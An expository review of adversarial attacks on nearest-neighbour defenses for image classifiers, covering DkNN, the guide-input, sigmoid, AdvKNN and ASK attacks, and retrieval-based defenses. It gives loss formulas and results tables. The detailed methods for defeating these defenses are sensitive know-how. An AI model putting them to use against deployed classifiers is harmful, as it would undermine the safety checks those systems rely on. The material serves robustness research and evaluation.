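DkNN recovered most CW images because they barely cross the network's decision boundary. Papernot and McDaniel set the attack's confidence margin to zero, so its objective did not reward changing an image further once another class had the highest score. Such a small change can flip the final label while leaving most of the neighbours the same. On MNIST, with 75 neighbours at each of four layers, an attack that changes only the last layer's neighbours leaves up to 225 of the 300 votes for the true label. The 94.4% is weak evidence of robustness, since another classifier with a slightly different boundary might also label many of these images correctly. Papernot and McDaniel report no results for a larger margin, which would push the images further into the wrong class.

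BIM keeps raising the loss after the image crosses the decision boundary. On MNIST it took 100 steps of 0.01, so it could reach its perturbation limit of 0.25 in 25 steps and use the other 75 to raise the loss further. This moves the representation well into the region of the wrong class, in more layers than just the last. FGSM can change the image as much as BIM can, but it relies on a single gradient, which is a poor guide over such a large step. Its results fall between those of the other two attacks.

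The neighbours' labels fit this explanation. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an image's 75 nearest neighbours at each layer. The count fell from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, but attacked images had more labels at the early layers. They also had fewer neighbours that agreed with the network's final label, and CW images had especially few. Sitawarin and Wagner examined the five nearest neighbours of a handwritten 6 at each of four layers. All 20 were 6s before any attack. After attacks that made DkNN read the image as a 5, most of the first-layer neighbours were still 6s, but almost all of the last-layer neighbours were 5s. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, observed that DkNN's trade-off between robustness and accuracy becomes much steeper at deeper layers.

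DkNN still mislabelled more than 80% of BIM images on every dataset, so the defense depends on flagging those errors. Credibility separated attacked images from clean ones better than softmax confidence did. On traffic signs, credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked images, while under FGSM and BIM the network often gave wrong labels with confidence above 0.9. But a credibility threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to about half of clean images. Papernot and McDaniel didn't choose a threshold or report what share of attacks a threshold would catch.

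Researchers still make this comparison. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) applies DkNN to choosing the direction of a radio beam. The softmax classifier mislabelled more than 70% of adversarial examples with a confidence above 0.9, while DkNN tended to give such inputs low credibility. However, softmax is an easy baseline to beat. *DANCE* uses a one-layer version of DkNN with the original 75 neighbours as a baseline for uncertainty estimates.

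Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which appeared a month before the DkNN paper, calls for anyone proposing a defense to attempt an adaptive attack on it, and Papernot and McDaniel did attempt one.

### The guide-input attack

They borrowed it from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. The attacker picks a *guide*, an image from another class, and changes the original image $x$ until its representation at some layer $\lambda$ is as close as possible to that of the guide $g$:

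$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \| f_\lambda(x') - f_\lambda(g) \|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \| x' - x \|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Sabour and colleagues tested this attack on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In a test with 100 random pairs of images and a budget of 10 out of 255 brightness levels, the network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the original's label. In another test at the same late layer, 71% of the altered images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as their guides. The attack can therefore copy a guide's neighbours along with its label, which directly threatens a neighbour vote.

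Early layers were harder to match. With the same budget, altering the image reduced its distance from the guide to 12% of the original at the late layer, but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer.

Papernot and McDaniel assumed an attacker who knows the training set. As the guide, they took the image from another class that was closest to the original at the first layer. They aimed the attack at that layer, the hardest target. An image that matched the guide exactly there would also match it at every later layer. The attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They report no result for traffic signs.

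This was a weak attack, as their own results show. BIM, which ignores DkNN, had cut its accuracy on MNIST to 16.8% at a budget of 0.25, 82 points below its accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, BIM lowered its accuracy by 73 points at half the budget of the guide-input attack. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as one that ignores the defense, since the attacker can use either. Carlini and colleagues' checklist, which *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through in a revised version, includes verifying that adaptive attacks outperform all others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. By that measure, DkNN's accuracy on MNIST could be no higher than 16.8%.

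The attack did poorly partly because its goal was stricter than necessary. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class and doesn't have to imitate any particular image. The attacker also doesn't need to win the first layer's votes, because DkNN only adds up the votes from all layers. When they repeated the guide-input attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.2, DkNN still labelled 88.9% of the images correctly. Their own attack, which pulls an image towards many stored examples at every layer, cut this to 17.4%.

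### Did the attacked digits change their meaning?

Papernot and McDaniel interpret the successful attacks differently. They show grids of these attacks on SVHN and MNIST, sorted by original and predicted digit, and judge every SVHN image shown to be either ambiguous or altered so much that it now depicts the predicted digit. On this reading, an attacker has to change what the picture shows in order to change DkNN's prediction, so the new label is not clearly a mistake. They conclude that a norm is a poor way to define which changes people would overlook.

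This isn't enough to discount the 70%. They would have to show that people also misread most of the altered images, but they report only their own impression of the examples in the grid. They don't give the credibility of these images either, although a low score for ambiguous digits would have supported their case. BIM also did more damage on SVHN with half the budget, and they don't claim that people misread those images. They suggest only that BIM images carry some characteristics of the wrong class, which might explain why these images often fool other networks too.

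The reading is more plausible for SVHN than for MNIST because of the size of the budget. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 leaves a fully white stroke at 0.7 or brighter and a fully black background at 0.3 or darker, so the original digit remains visible, though thin grey strokes are easier to obscure. The photographed house numbers in SVHN often have little contrast. Darkening a digit by 0.1 and lightening the wall behind it by 0.1 reduces the difference between them by 0.2, which could be enough to erase a faint stroke.

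Other work confirms that perturbations within the usual budgets can change an image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a search for such images on MNIST, within the norm limits that robust models were supposed to withstand. The search found images that a panel of people labelled differently from the models. Papernot and McDaniel needed a similar panel to support their claim. But because the search deliberately looked for altered meanings, it doesn't show how often the guide-input attack produces them.

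Sabour and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in networks with no neighbour vote. Their method often failed on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters unless they allowed perturbations large enough to leave visible traces of the guide image. They found no such traces in natural images. The ambiguous digits may therefore be due more to this attack, and to small, simple images, than to DkNN.

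*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives some support to Papernot and McDaniel's view, though it tested a simpler classifier than DkNN. In its MNIST experiments, a nearest-neighbour classifier resisted BIM much better than an ordinarily trained network, but it was vulnerable to an attack that moved images away from neighbours of the true class and towards neighbours of other classes. The images from this second attack looked very different from the BIM images, which the paper takes as evidence that nearest-neighbour classification comes closer to the boundaries people draw between digits.

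In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 paper, some images altered under an L2 limit became ambiguous, such as a 4 whose top had closed so that it looked like a 9. Changes made under an L-infinity limit were usually spread over the whole image and did not noticeably alter its meaning. This too is a judgement by eye, but it contradicts the idea that an attacker has to redraw the digit to change DkNN's label.

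The idea holds up better for wrong answers with high credibility. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) found that an improved attack on MNIST needed an average L2 change of 1.75 to fool DkNN, compared with 1.40 for the plain network under CW, and the resulting images had very low credibility. Raising credibility to at least 0.275, which required about 98% of the neighbours to support the wrong answer, took an average change of 3.39, and reaching a credibility of 1 took 4.03. Changes of this size were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit, so Sitawarin and Wagner thought credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, though a better attack might prove them wrong.

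## How does an attacker fool a vote among neighbours?

A gradient attack such as PGD needs a number that changes a little whenever the image changes a little. A vote among neighbours doesn't supply one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) writes the vote as a sum over the $n$ stored examples $u_i$ and their labels $y_i$:

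$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\|x - u_i\| \le d_k(x)\}$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest example, so only the $k$ nearest examples count. The sign of the sum gives the label.

Suppose that 60 of an image's 75 neighbours are 5s and 15 are 6s. If each 5 counts as +1 and each 6 as −1, the sum is 45. Almost any tiny change to a pixel leaves the same 75 neighbours in place, so the sum stays at 45 and its gradient is zero. PGD multiplies each step by the sign of the gradient, so the image doesn't change. Occasionally a change replaces a 5 with a 6, and the sum jumps to 43, but it has no gradient at the jump.

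Standard attack software fails against such a classifier, even when the image is very close to getting a wrong label, because the vote has no gradient to follow. Early tests worked around this in ways that favoured the defense. FGSM, BIM and CW followed the gradient of the network's own loss, which changes the image's neighbours only as a side effect. Papernot and McDaniel's guide-input attack followed the gradient of the distance to one guide image, but getting close to that image is a stricter goal than winning a vote.

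The vote still has a boundary between labels, and a smoother function can describe it. With two classes and three neighbours, the class whose second-nearest example is closer wins, because it has at least two of the three votes. In the worked example of the nearest-neighbour rule, the second-nearest cat was 1.12 from the new image and the second-nearest dog was 2.83, so "cat" won. The difference between those distances changes smoothly almost everywhere, and its sign always agrees with the vote. The 2025 paper extends this to any odd $k$ with a three-layer network that has the same decision boundary as the vote. The network is meant to explain predictions, but an attacker could follow its gradient.

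Finding the *smallest* change that works is harder. For $k = 1$, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed moving the image in a straight line towards each stored example of another class and keeping the shortest move that changes the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) shows that this method, which they believed was optimal, can miss the smallest change. For example, if an image is at (0, 0), with a stored example of its own class at (0, 1) and one of another class at (2, 0), moving it straight towards the second example changes the label after a distance of 0.75. Moving it at a slant, so that it also gets further from the first example, changes the label after 0.67.

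The number of regions an exact method must check grows exponentially with $k$. A network between the pixels and the neighbour search also bends those regions, which rules out the exact methods that work on raw pixels. Practical attacks on deep neighbour votes are therefore approximate. They find a change that fools the classifier, but not necessarily the smallest one.

### Replacing the vote with a sigmoid

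Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack replaces the yes-or-no test of whether an example is among the $k$ nearest with a smooth score. Against DkNN, their white-box attacker has the calibration set as well as the network and the stored examples, so the attacker can compute an altered image's credibility before using it.

1. Choose a target class. This is the wrong class whose average image is closest to the image under attack.
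2. Choose $m$ stored examples of that class. Sitawarin and Wagner took the 75 whose first-layer representations were closest to that of the image.
3. Set a threshold $\eta_\lambda$ for each layer, equal to the average distance from a training image to its own 75th nearest neighbour. A stored example closer than this would probably get a vote.
4. Score each chosen example at each layer with a sigmoid, which is near 0 if the example is well inside the threshold and near 1 if it is well outside.
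5. Add up the scores over all examples and layers, and use gradient descent to find the change $\delta$ that makes the total as small as possible within the budget.

In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i \, \sigma\big( \| f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x + \delta) \|_2 - \eta_\lambda \big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha u}}$$

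The weight $w_i$ is 1 for examples of the target class. It would be −1 for examples of the true class, which the attacker wants to push away, but the attack on DkNN used only target-class examples. The steepness $\alpha$ sets how closely the sigmoid imitates the hard test. Sitawarin and Wagner fixed it at 4, which gives these values:

| Distance minus threshold | Hard test | Sigmoid score | Slope of the sigmoid |
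|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0 | jumps | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The sigmoid's slope determines how strongly each example pulls on the image. The slope is greatest at the threshold, so the attack focuses on examples that are close to gaining or losing a vote. An example far inside the threshold already has its vote, and one far outside is probably not worth pursuing. A steeper sigmoid would approximate the vote more closely but would leave most examples with almost no slope, which brings back the original problem.

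Unlike the guide-input attack, the sigmoid attack works on all layers at once. Its main inaccuracy is that it keeps the thresholds and chosen examples fixed, while the true distance to the 75th neighbour changes as the attack alters the image.

### Results on handwritten digits

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original settings and ran 400 steps of gradient descent per attack. They didn't test other datasets, citing past research that found other tasks easier to attack. They also tried a simple attack that blends the image with the average image of another class until the label changes. The last two columns of the table cover only the images that each attack caused DkNN to misclassify.

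| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Mean L2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Blend with class average | none | 13.13% | 4.41 | 0.02 |
| Guide-input | L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide-input | L2, kept small by a penalty | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | L2, kept small by a penalty | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
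| Guide-input | L2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | L2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the sigmoid attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero. With only a penalty on the L2 size of the change, it fooled DkNN on every image, with an average L2 change of 2.164. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that would be a shift of about 0.08 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

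The gap between 88.91% and 17.44% shows how much a defense's apparent strength can depend on the attack. It also makes the sigmoid attack look more impressive than it is, because BIM had already done about as much damage in Papernot and McDaniel's own tests, at a budget of 0.25. The sigmoid attack needed a budget a fifth smaller, but on a separately trained network, and Sitawarin and Wagner didn't run BIM for comparison. Its clearer advantage is that it can raise the credibility of the wrong answer.

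### Does a credibility threshold stop the attack?

About 55% of clean test images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1, while most of the attacked images fell below 0.1. Rejecting images with a credibility below 0.1 still lets through 28% of adversarial examples at an L-infinity budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, and it lowers accuracy on clean digits to 91.15%.

The attack fools DkNN on about 83% of images at the smaller budget. If the 28% refers only to successful attacks, roughly 23% of all attacked images would get a wrong label and pass the filter. At the larger budget every attack succeeds, so the share is 43%. The defense also lowers accuracy by nearly 8 points on a task that ordinary networks almost solve.

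These figures probably overstate how well the defense works, because the sigmoid attack isn't designed to raise credibility. Giving the attack more room alone raised the average credibility of wrong answers to 0.38 (last row of the table). Sitawarin and Wagner expected that more target examples, more steps or a smaller threshold $\eta$ would raise it further. They also point out that SVHN and the GTSRB traffic signs have more clean images with low credibility than MNIST, so a credibility threshold would reject even more clean images there.

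Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a more robust signal of an attack than an ordinary network's softmax score. Papernot and McDaniel's tests support this for attacks that ignore the defense, but Sitawarin and Wagner didn't measure softmax scores on the images they attacked. A defender needs a credibility threshold that stops most attacks and keeps most clean images, and their MNIST histogram has no such threshold.

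### Training a network to imitate the vote

*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network to imitate the vote instead of using a hand-made approximation such as a sigmoid. This "deep kNN block" is a single fully connected layer that takes the representation at some layer and outputs a probability for each class. The attacker trains it on the real neighbour votes, attaches it to the original network and then runs FGSM or BIM through the block instead of the network's final layer.

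Li and colleagues found that training the block only on the winning label wasn't enough, because DkNN adds up vote shares from several layers. Suppose 60% of the neighbours support one class and 40% another. With a loss based only on the winning label, an output of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a loss of 0.11, while the correct shares of 0.6 and 0.4 get 0.51. They therefore added a second loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the block's output is from the true shares. It is 0.31 for the first output and 0 for the second. In the combined loss, the label part has a weight of 0.3.

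The table gives DkNN's accuracy under each version of the attack. All of them used the same settings as the original DkNN tests.

| Dataset | Attack | Network's own gradient | Block trained on labels | Block trained on labels and shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 54.90% | 28.57% | 28.08% |
| MNIST | BIM | 16.80% | 6.49% | 5.97% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 28.60% | 22.89% | 19.94% |
| SVHN | BIM | 17.90% | 13.98% | 10.23% |
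| FashionMNIST | FGSM | 31.65% | 30.38% | 24.65% |
| FashionMNIST | BIM | 16.28% | 14.87% | 12.88% |

The block helped most on MNIST, where Li and colleagues give the best figure as 5.71% in their text and 5.97% in their results table. The gains on SVHN and FashionMNIST are smaller, and some of the improvement may not come from the attack. The MNIST and SVHN figures in the third column match Papernot and McDaniel's 2018 results to the decimal, but Li and colleagues trained their own networks, which had slightly different accuracy on clean images. If they copied those figures, the columns compare different networks.

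They also attacked a vote taken only at the last convolutional layer. On FashionMNIST, BIM with the network's own gradient reduced that classifier's accuracy to 5.82%. Adding the block weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 7.54%. A vote at a late layer depends on much the same features as the network's final label, so an attack on the label can work nearly as well as an attack on the vote.

Li and colleagues report that their attacked images had an average credibility of 0.46 with an L2 change of 3.0, compared with 0.10 and 3.5 for the sigmoid attack. They chose the sigmoid attack's L-infinity result for this comparison, but its L2 version reached 0.38 with a change of 3.4, so the real difference is modest. Their test of a stricter threshold is more informative. Rejecting all images with a credibility below 0.5 caught 71% of one set of attacked images, but it also rejected 48% of the clean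 ones.

They also tested the attacked images on a different network, to simulate an attacker without access to the target. DkNN on that network labelled 70.0% of the BIM images correctly with the block and 72.6% without it. Imitating one network's neighbours therefore gave an attacker little advantage against another network.

### Looking for the smallest change

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner went back to their own attack and repaired several weak points.

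- They replaced the sigmoid with a hinge, $\max\{w_i(d_i^2 - \eta^2) + \Delta,\, 0\}$, where $d_i$ is the distance to stored example $i$ and $\Delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents ties. An example outside the threshold keeps pulling however far away it is, and the pull stops once the example is inside.
- The attack recomputes the thresholds and the chosen examples at regular intervals, typically every 10 to 100 steps, so that they stay close to the real vote as the image moves.
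- Half of the chosen examples come from the true class, and the attack pushes the image away from them.
- Besides starting from the original image, the attack makes several further attempts that start from nearby images of other classes and work back towards the original. This helps because the network's curved loss can trap gradient descent before it reaches a wrong label.

They measured the average L2 change needed to fool each classifier on the first 100 MNIST test images that it labelled correctly. A larger number means a more robust classifier. In the table, "adversarially trained" means that the underlying network was trained on attacked images, and the single-layer classifier takes a vote among the five nearest neighbours at the last convolutional layer.

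| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Change found by the 2019 attack | Change found by the 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer vote | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer vote, adversarially trained | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

The older attack also failed on 6% of images for the ordinary single-layer vote and on 3% for the adversarially trained one, while the new attack succeeded on every image. The new attack also found smaller changes for every classifier, and those for the single-layer votes were more than a fifth smaller.

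Without any neighbour vote, the CW attack needed a change of 1.40 to fool the ordinary network and 2.83 to fool the adversarially trained one. Adding a vote to the ordinary network raised the change needed by about 9% for the single-layer version and 26% for DkNN. No neighbour vote was as hard to fool as an adversarially trained network on its own, even when the vote used such a network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CW and the new attack may miss the true minimum by different amounts. The votes were more accurate on clean images, with 98.71% for the best adversarially trained one against 96.47% for the network alone. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a small MNIST version of the web-image defense, for which Dubey and colleagues had designed their own white-box attacks.

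The results so far are all on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, used a version of their first attack to test a single-layer vote of 75 neighbours on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With an ordinary network, the vote made the classifier easier to fool, reducing the average change needed from 0.21 to 0.14. With an adversarially trained network, the vote raised the average change needed from 1.24 to 2.30 but lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5%.

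They presented that second result as a defense that beat the best published ones, but the 2020 attack makes this less certain. On MNIST, the attack cut the estimate for the same kind of classifier by 22%. A similar cut on CIFAR-10 would lower 2.30 to about 1.8, still well above 1.24, but the cut there might not be similar.

In the same 2019 paper, one MNIST network, adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget, at first seemed very robust with a neighbour vote on top. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the gradient attack was failing because the network's gradients were masked, so they switched to a boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original while checking only the predicted label. On the first 100 test images, it found successful changes averaging about 2.0 in size, much smaller than those the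 gradient attack had found. On two other networks the boundary attack did no better on average, so the gradient attack had not been failing in the same way there. The boundary attack was too slow to run on the whole test set, which limits its use as a routine check.

### Comparing classes instead of counting votes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, removed the threshold altogether. Their adversarial soft k-nearest-neighbour (ASK) loss finds the $K$ stored examples of every class that are closest to the clean image at a given layer. It then compares how similar the altered image $x'$ is, on average, to each of these groups:

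$$S_c = \exp\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\cos\big(f_\lambda(x'), f_\lambda(x_{c,k})\big)}{\tau} \right), \qquad L_{\text{ASK}} = -\log \frac{S_y}{\sum_{c} S_c}$$

Here $x_{c,k}$ is the $k$-th closest example of class $c$, $y$ is the true class, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The attacker raises this loss with PGD steps. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.03, as in their experiments, and an image has an average similarity of 0.90 to its own class and 0.84 to the closest rival, with all other classes far behind. The loss is then 0.13. If the attack changes those similarities to 0.86 and 0.88, the loss rises to 1.08. The similarities change only slightly, but the rival class's examples are now closer on average, and the vote depends on which examples are closest.

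The loss compares classes with each other, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what distance counts as close. It also includes all the wrong classes, so the attacker doesn't have to pick one target. A version that targets a single class gave similar results on CIFAR-10 but was stronger for one layer on Imagenette, leaving 29.4% accuracy instead of 35.9%.

Wang and colleagues tested larger networks and harder images than the earlier papers did. They used VGG16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes shrunk to 128 pixels on a side. Results on all thousand ImageNet classes could be quite different. Both networks had adversarial training, so these results show how much a vote adds to an already hardened network. The vote used five neighbours and the third block of layers, the fourth, or both. The table gives DkNN's accuracy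 under each attack, with L-infinity budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset and budget | Voting layers | ASK | AdvKNN | Sigmoid (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | block 3 | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | block 4 | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | both | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Imagenette, 8 | block 3 | 34.4% | 58.8% | 51.4% |
| Imagenette, 8 | block 4 | 26.7% | 44.9% | 56.5% |
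| Imagenette, 8 | both | 34.5% | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Imagenette, 4 | block 3 | 55.2% | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Imagenette, 4 | block 4 | 56.2% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Imagenette, 4 | both | 60.2% | 70.2% | 68.1% |

ASK beat the other two attacks in every test. Wang and colleagues claim an advantage of at least 13 points, which holds at a budget of 8 but shrinks to as little as 3 points at a budget of 4. They compared ASK with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack instead of the improved 2020 version, which was the strongest earlier competitor. Running ASK for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that 20 steps had nearly reached the limit of what this loss can achieve.

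The CIFAR-10 network without a vote had 31.7% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. A vote at block 4 appears to add about 19 points when tested with the older attacks, but it adds 5 under ASK. On Imagenette, the vote at block 4 adds 7 points to the network's 19.6%. The vote therefore still helps, though a stronger attack could reduce the benefit further.

Wang and colleagues then had more layers vote, which is relevant to DkNN's central claim that an attacker will struggle to fool every layer at once. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 36.7% with one voting block, 41.0% with two, 41.5% with three and with four, and 40.1% with all five. Adding layers earlier than the second block brought almost no further gain. In this network, those layers hadn't learned features good enough to separate the classes even on clean images, though they are supposed to be the hardest to fool.

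Hiding the details of the vote helped the defender only a little. When the vote used block 4, attacking block 3 left 55.2% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for attacking block 4. But attacking both blocks at once left 37.1%, almost as low as attacking the right block alone. When DkNN used 75 neighbours, accuracy under attack was 46.8% if the attacker assumed 15 and 40.8% if the attacker had the right number.

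Wang and colleagues explain this transfer with a theorem about mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that the mutual information between the attacked image and the stored examples of its true class is at least $\log(C-1)$ minus the ASK loss, where $C$ is the number of classes. Raising the loss lowers this minimum, but the actual mutual information can stay high, so the experiments with mismatched layers are better evidence for the transfer than the theorem is.

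They also give a simpler account of which images are vulnerable, based on each image's 50 nearest neighbours before the attack. The neighbours all agreed for 87% of the images that survived, compared with 23% of those that the attack fooled. An image in a mixed neighbourhood needs a smaller push to change class than one deep inside its own class. Clean images in mixed neighbourhoods are also likely to have low credibility, so a defender who rejects low-credibility images gives up many that were easiest to attack anyway.

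### Attacks on the features since 2025

Several recent papers attack the features that a neighbour search relies on, or replace the vote with something that standard attacks can handle. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) uses PGD against DINOv2, a widely used image network trained without labels. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images while keeping the pixel change small, and it needs no labels or stored examples. DINOv2 was extremely vulnerable to it. The paper didn't test a neighbour classifier, but an image whose features have moved far away will probably have different neighbours. The attacker may not control the resulting label, since nothing steers the features towards a particular class.

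*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to attacking neighbours directly. The systems it attacks store features from a few normal images, four in the main comparison, and flag a test image whose features are far from all of them. Unlike a count of labels, the distance to the nearest stored feature has a usable gradient, so ordinary PGD applies. With 20 steps and a budget of 8 out of 255, the smallest of three DINOv2 networks (22 million parameters) was more robust than the versions with 86 and 304 million. It was also the best on clean images, and its lead grew under attack. The paper's explanation is that more layers amplify a small change in the image into a larger shift in the features. If that holds for classifiers too, moving a neighbour vote to a bigger and more accurate network could make it easier to fool.

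*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a classifier that uses L2 distances in feature space against the attacks in RobustBench, a standardized robustness benchmark. Such a classifier is easier to test reliably than a vote because it gives the attacker a gradient.

A failed attack doesn't prove that no small change can fool the vote, so some researchers look for guarantees. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proves that an image keeps the same $K$ neighbours under attack if its features shift by a limited amount and the remaining stored examples are sufficiently farther away than the neighbours. By the triangle inequality, if the features move by at most 0.02, no distance changes by more than 0.02, so a neighbour at 1.00 can't change places with an outsider at 1.05. But the limit on the shift is based on its variance and allows a small probability of larger shifts, which an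 attacker will look for instead of choosing changes at random.

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 defense paper gives a guarantee without that loophole, but only for one neighbour and a network whose output can't change by more than its input does. An image then keeps its label under any change smaller than half the difference between its distances to the nearest example of a wrong class and the nearest example of the right class. On MNIST, the guarantee covered L2 changes of up to 0.86 on average, while their attack needed 1.82 to fool the same classifier. The smallest change that works lies between the two, because the guarantee is loose and the attack isn't optimal. They found no efficient way to compute this guarantee for a vote among many neighbours.

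## Can an image be classified by its neighbours among billions of web images?

The neighbour votes that attackers defeated on MNIST and CIFAR-10 drew on tens of thousands of training images. Dubey and colleagues tried databases of up to 50 billion web images. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbours of even a tampered photograph should be ordinary photographs of much the same thing. The defense relies only on this, whether or not tampering moves images off the image manifold, as Dubey and colleagues assume.

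### From a suspect image to a label

The defender starts with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

1. Run the network on every database image in advance. Store its softmax output and its representation at one chosen layer, compressed to 256 numbers.
2. When a suspect image arrives, compute the same 256 numbers for it.
3. Find the $K = 50$ database images whose numbers are closest by Euclidean distance.
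4. Look up the stored softmax outputs of those 50 images and take a weighted average.
5. Output the class with the highest average.

The database images need no human labels, because the network supplies a prediction for each.

Some of those images are useless. A web collection contains plenty of pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and the network spreads its softmax values thinly over many classes when it sees one. Dubey and colleagues therefore compared three ways of weighting a neighbour with softmax output $s$. Uniform weighting treats all neighbours alike:

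$$w = \frac{1}{K}$$

Entropy-based weighting measures how far the output is from an even spread over all $C$ classes:

$$w = \left| \log C + \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c \log s_c \right|$$

Diversity-based weighting sorts the values from largest to smallest, as $\hat{s}_1, \hat{s}_2, \dots$, and compares the top one with the next $M$:

$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{M+1} (\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m)^P$$

They set $M$ to 20 and $P$ to 3 after preliminary tests. For 1,000 classes, the formulas give these weights:

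| Neighbour's softmax output | Uniform | Entropy-based | Diversity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 on one class | 0.02 | 6.91 | 20 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.02 | 6.21 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 on each of ten classes | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 on every class | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. A neighbour split evenly among ten classes counts two-thirds as much as one that clearly shows a single class under the entropy formula, but less than a thousandth as much under the diversity formula. This probably explains why entropy weighting improved the results only a little and diversity weighting improved them more.

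### A network that learns to combine its neighbours

A year earlier, Zhao and Cho had trained a network to do the combining itself. Their retrieval-augmented convolutional network (RaCNN) uses a fixed feature extractor to find 5 or 10 neighbours $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$, then computes a representation $\phi$ of each one and of the input $x$. The final classifier sees only a blend of the neighbours' representations:

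$$P(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, \phi(x'_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta_j}}, \qquad \beta_k = \phi(x'_k)^\top U \phi(x)$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ are positive and add up to 1, so the blend lies in the neighbours' *convex hull*, the region they enclose. Finding the point in the hull closest to the input would require a computationally heavy optimisation for every image. Zhao and Cho replaced this optimisation with the matrix $U$, which they trained together with every other part of the network except the search.

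The classifier also has to behave well inside the hull, where there are few training examples. To train it there, Zhao and Cho draw random weights for the retrieved images and mix the images' representations and labels in those proportions. A mixture of 0.8 trout and 0.2 shark should get the label "0.8 trout, 0.2 shark". They call this *local mixup*, after an earlier method that mixes random pairs of training images.

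RaCNN's trained projection gives an attacker a way to influence the neighbours' weights, because the suspect image helps set them through $\phi(x)$. With ten neighbours and equal scores, each has a weight of 0.1, but raising one neighbour's score by 5 increases its weight to about 0.94. If even one retrieved image belongs to the wrong class, the attacker can try to give it almost all the weight. The web-scale defense of Dubey and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because its weights depend only on the neighbours' own softmax outputs, which the attacker can't change.

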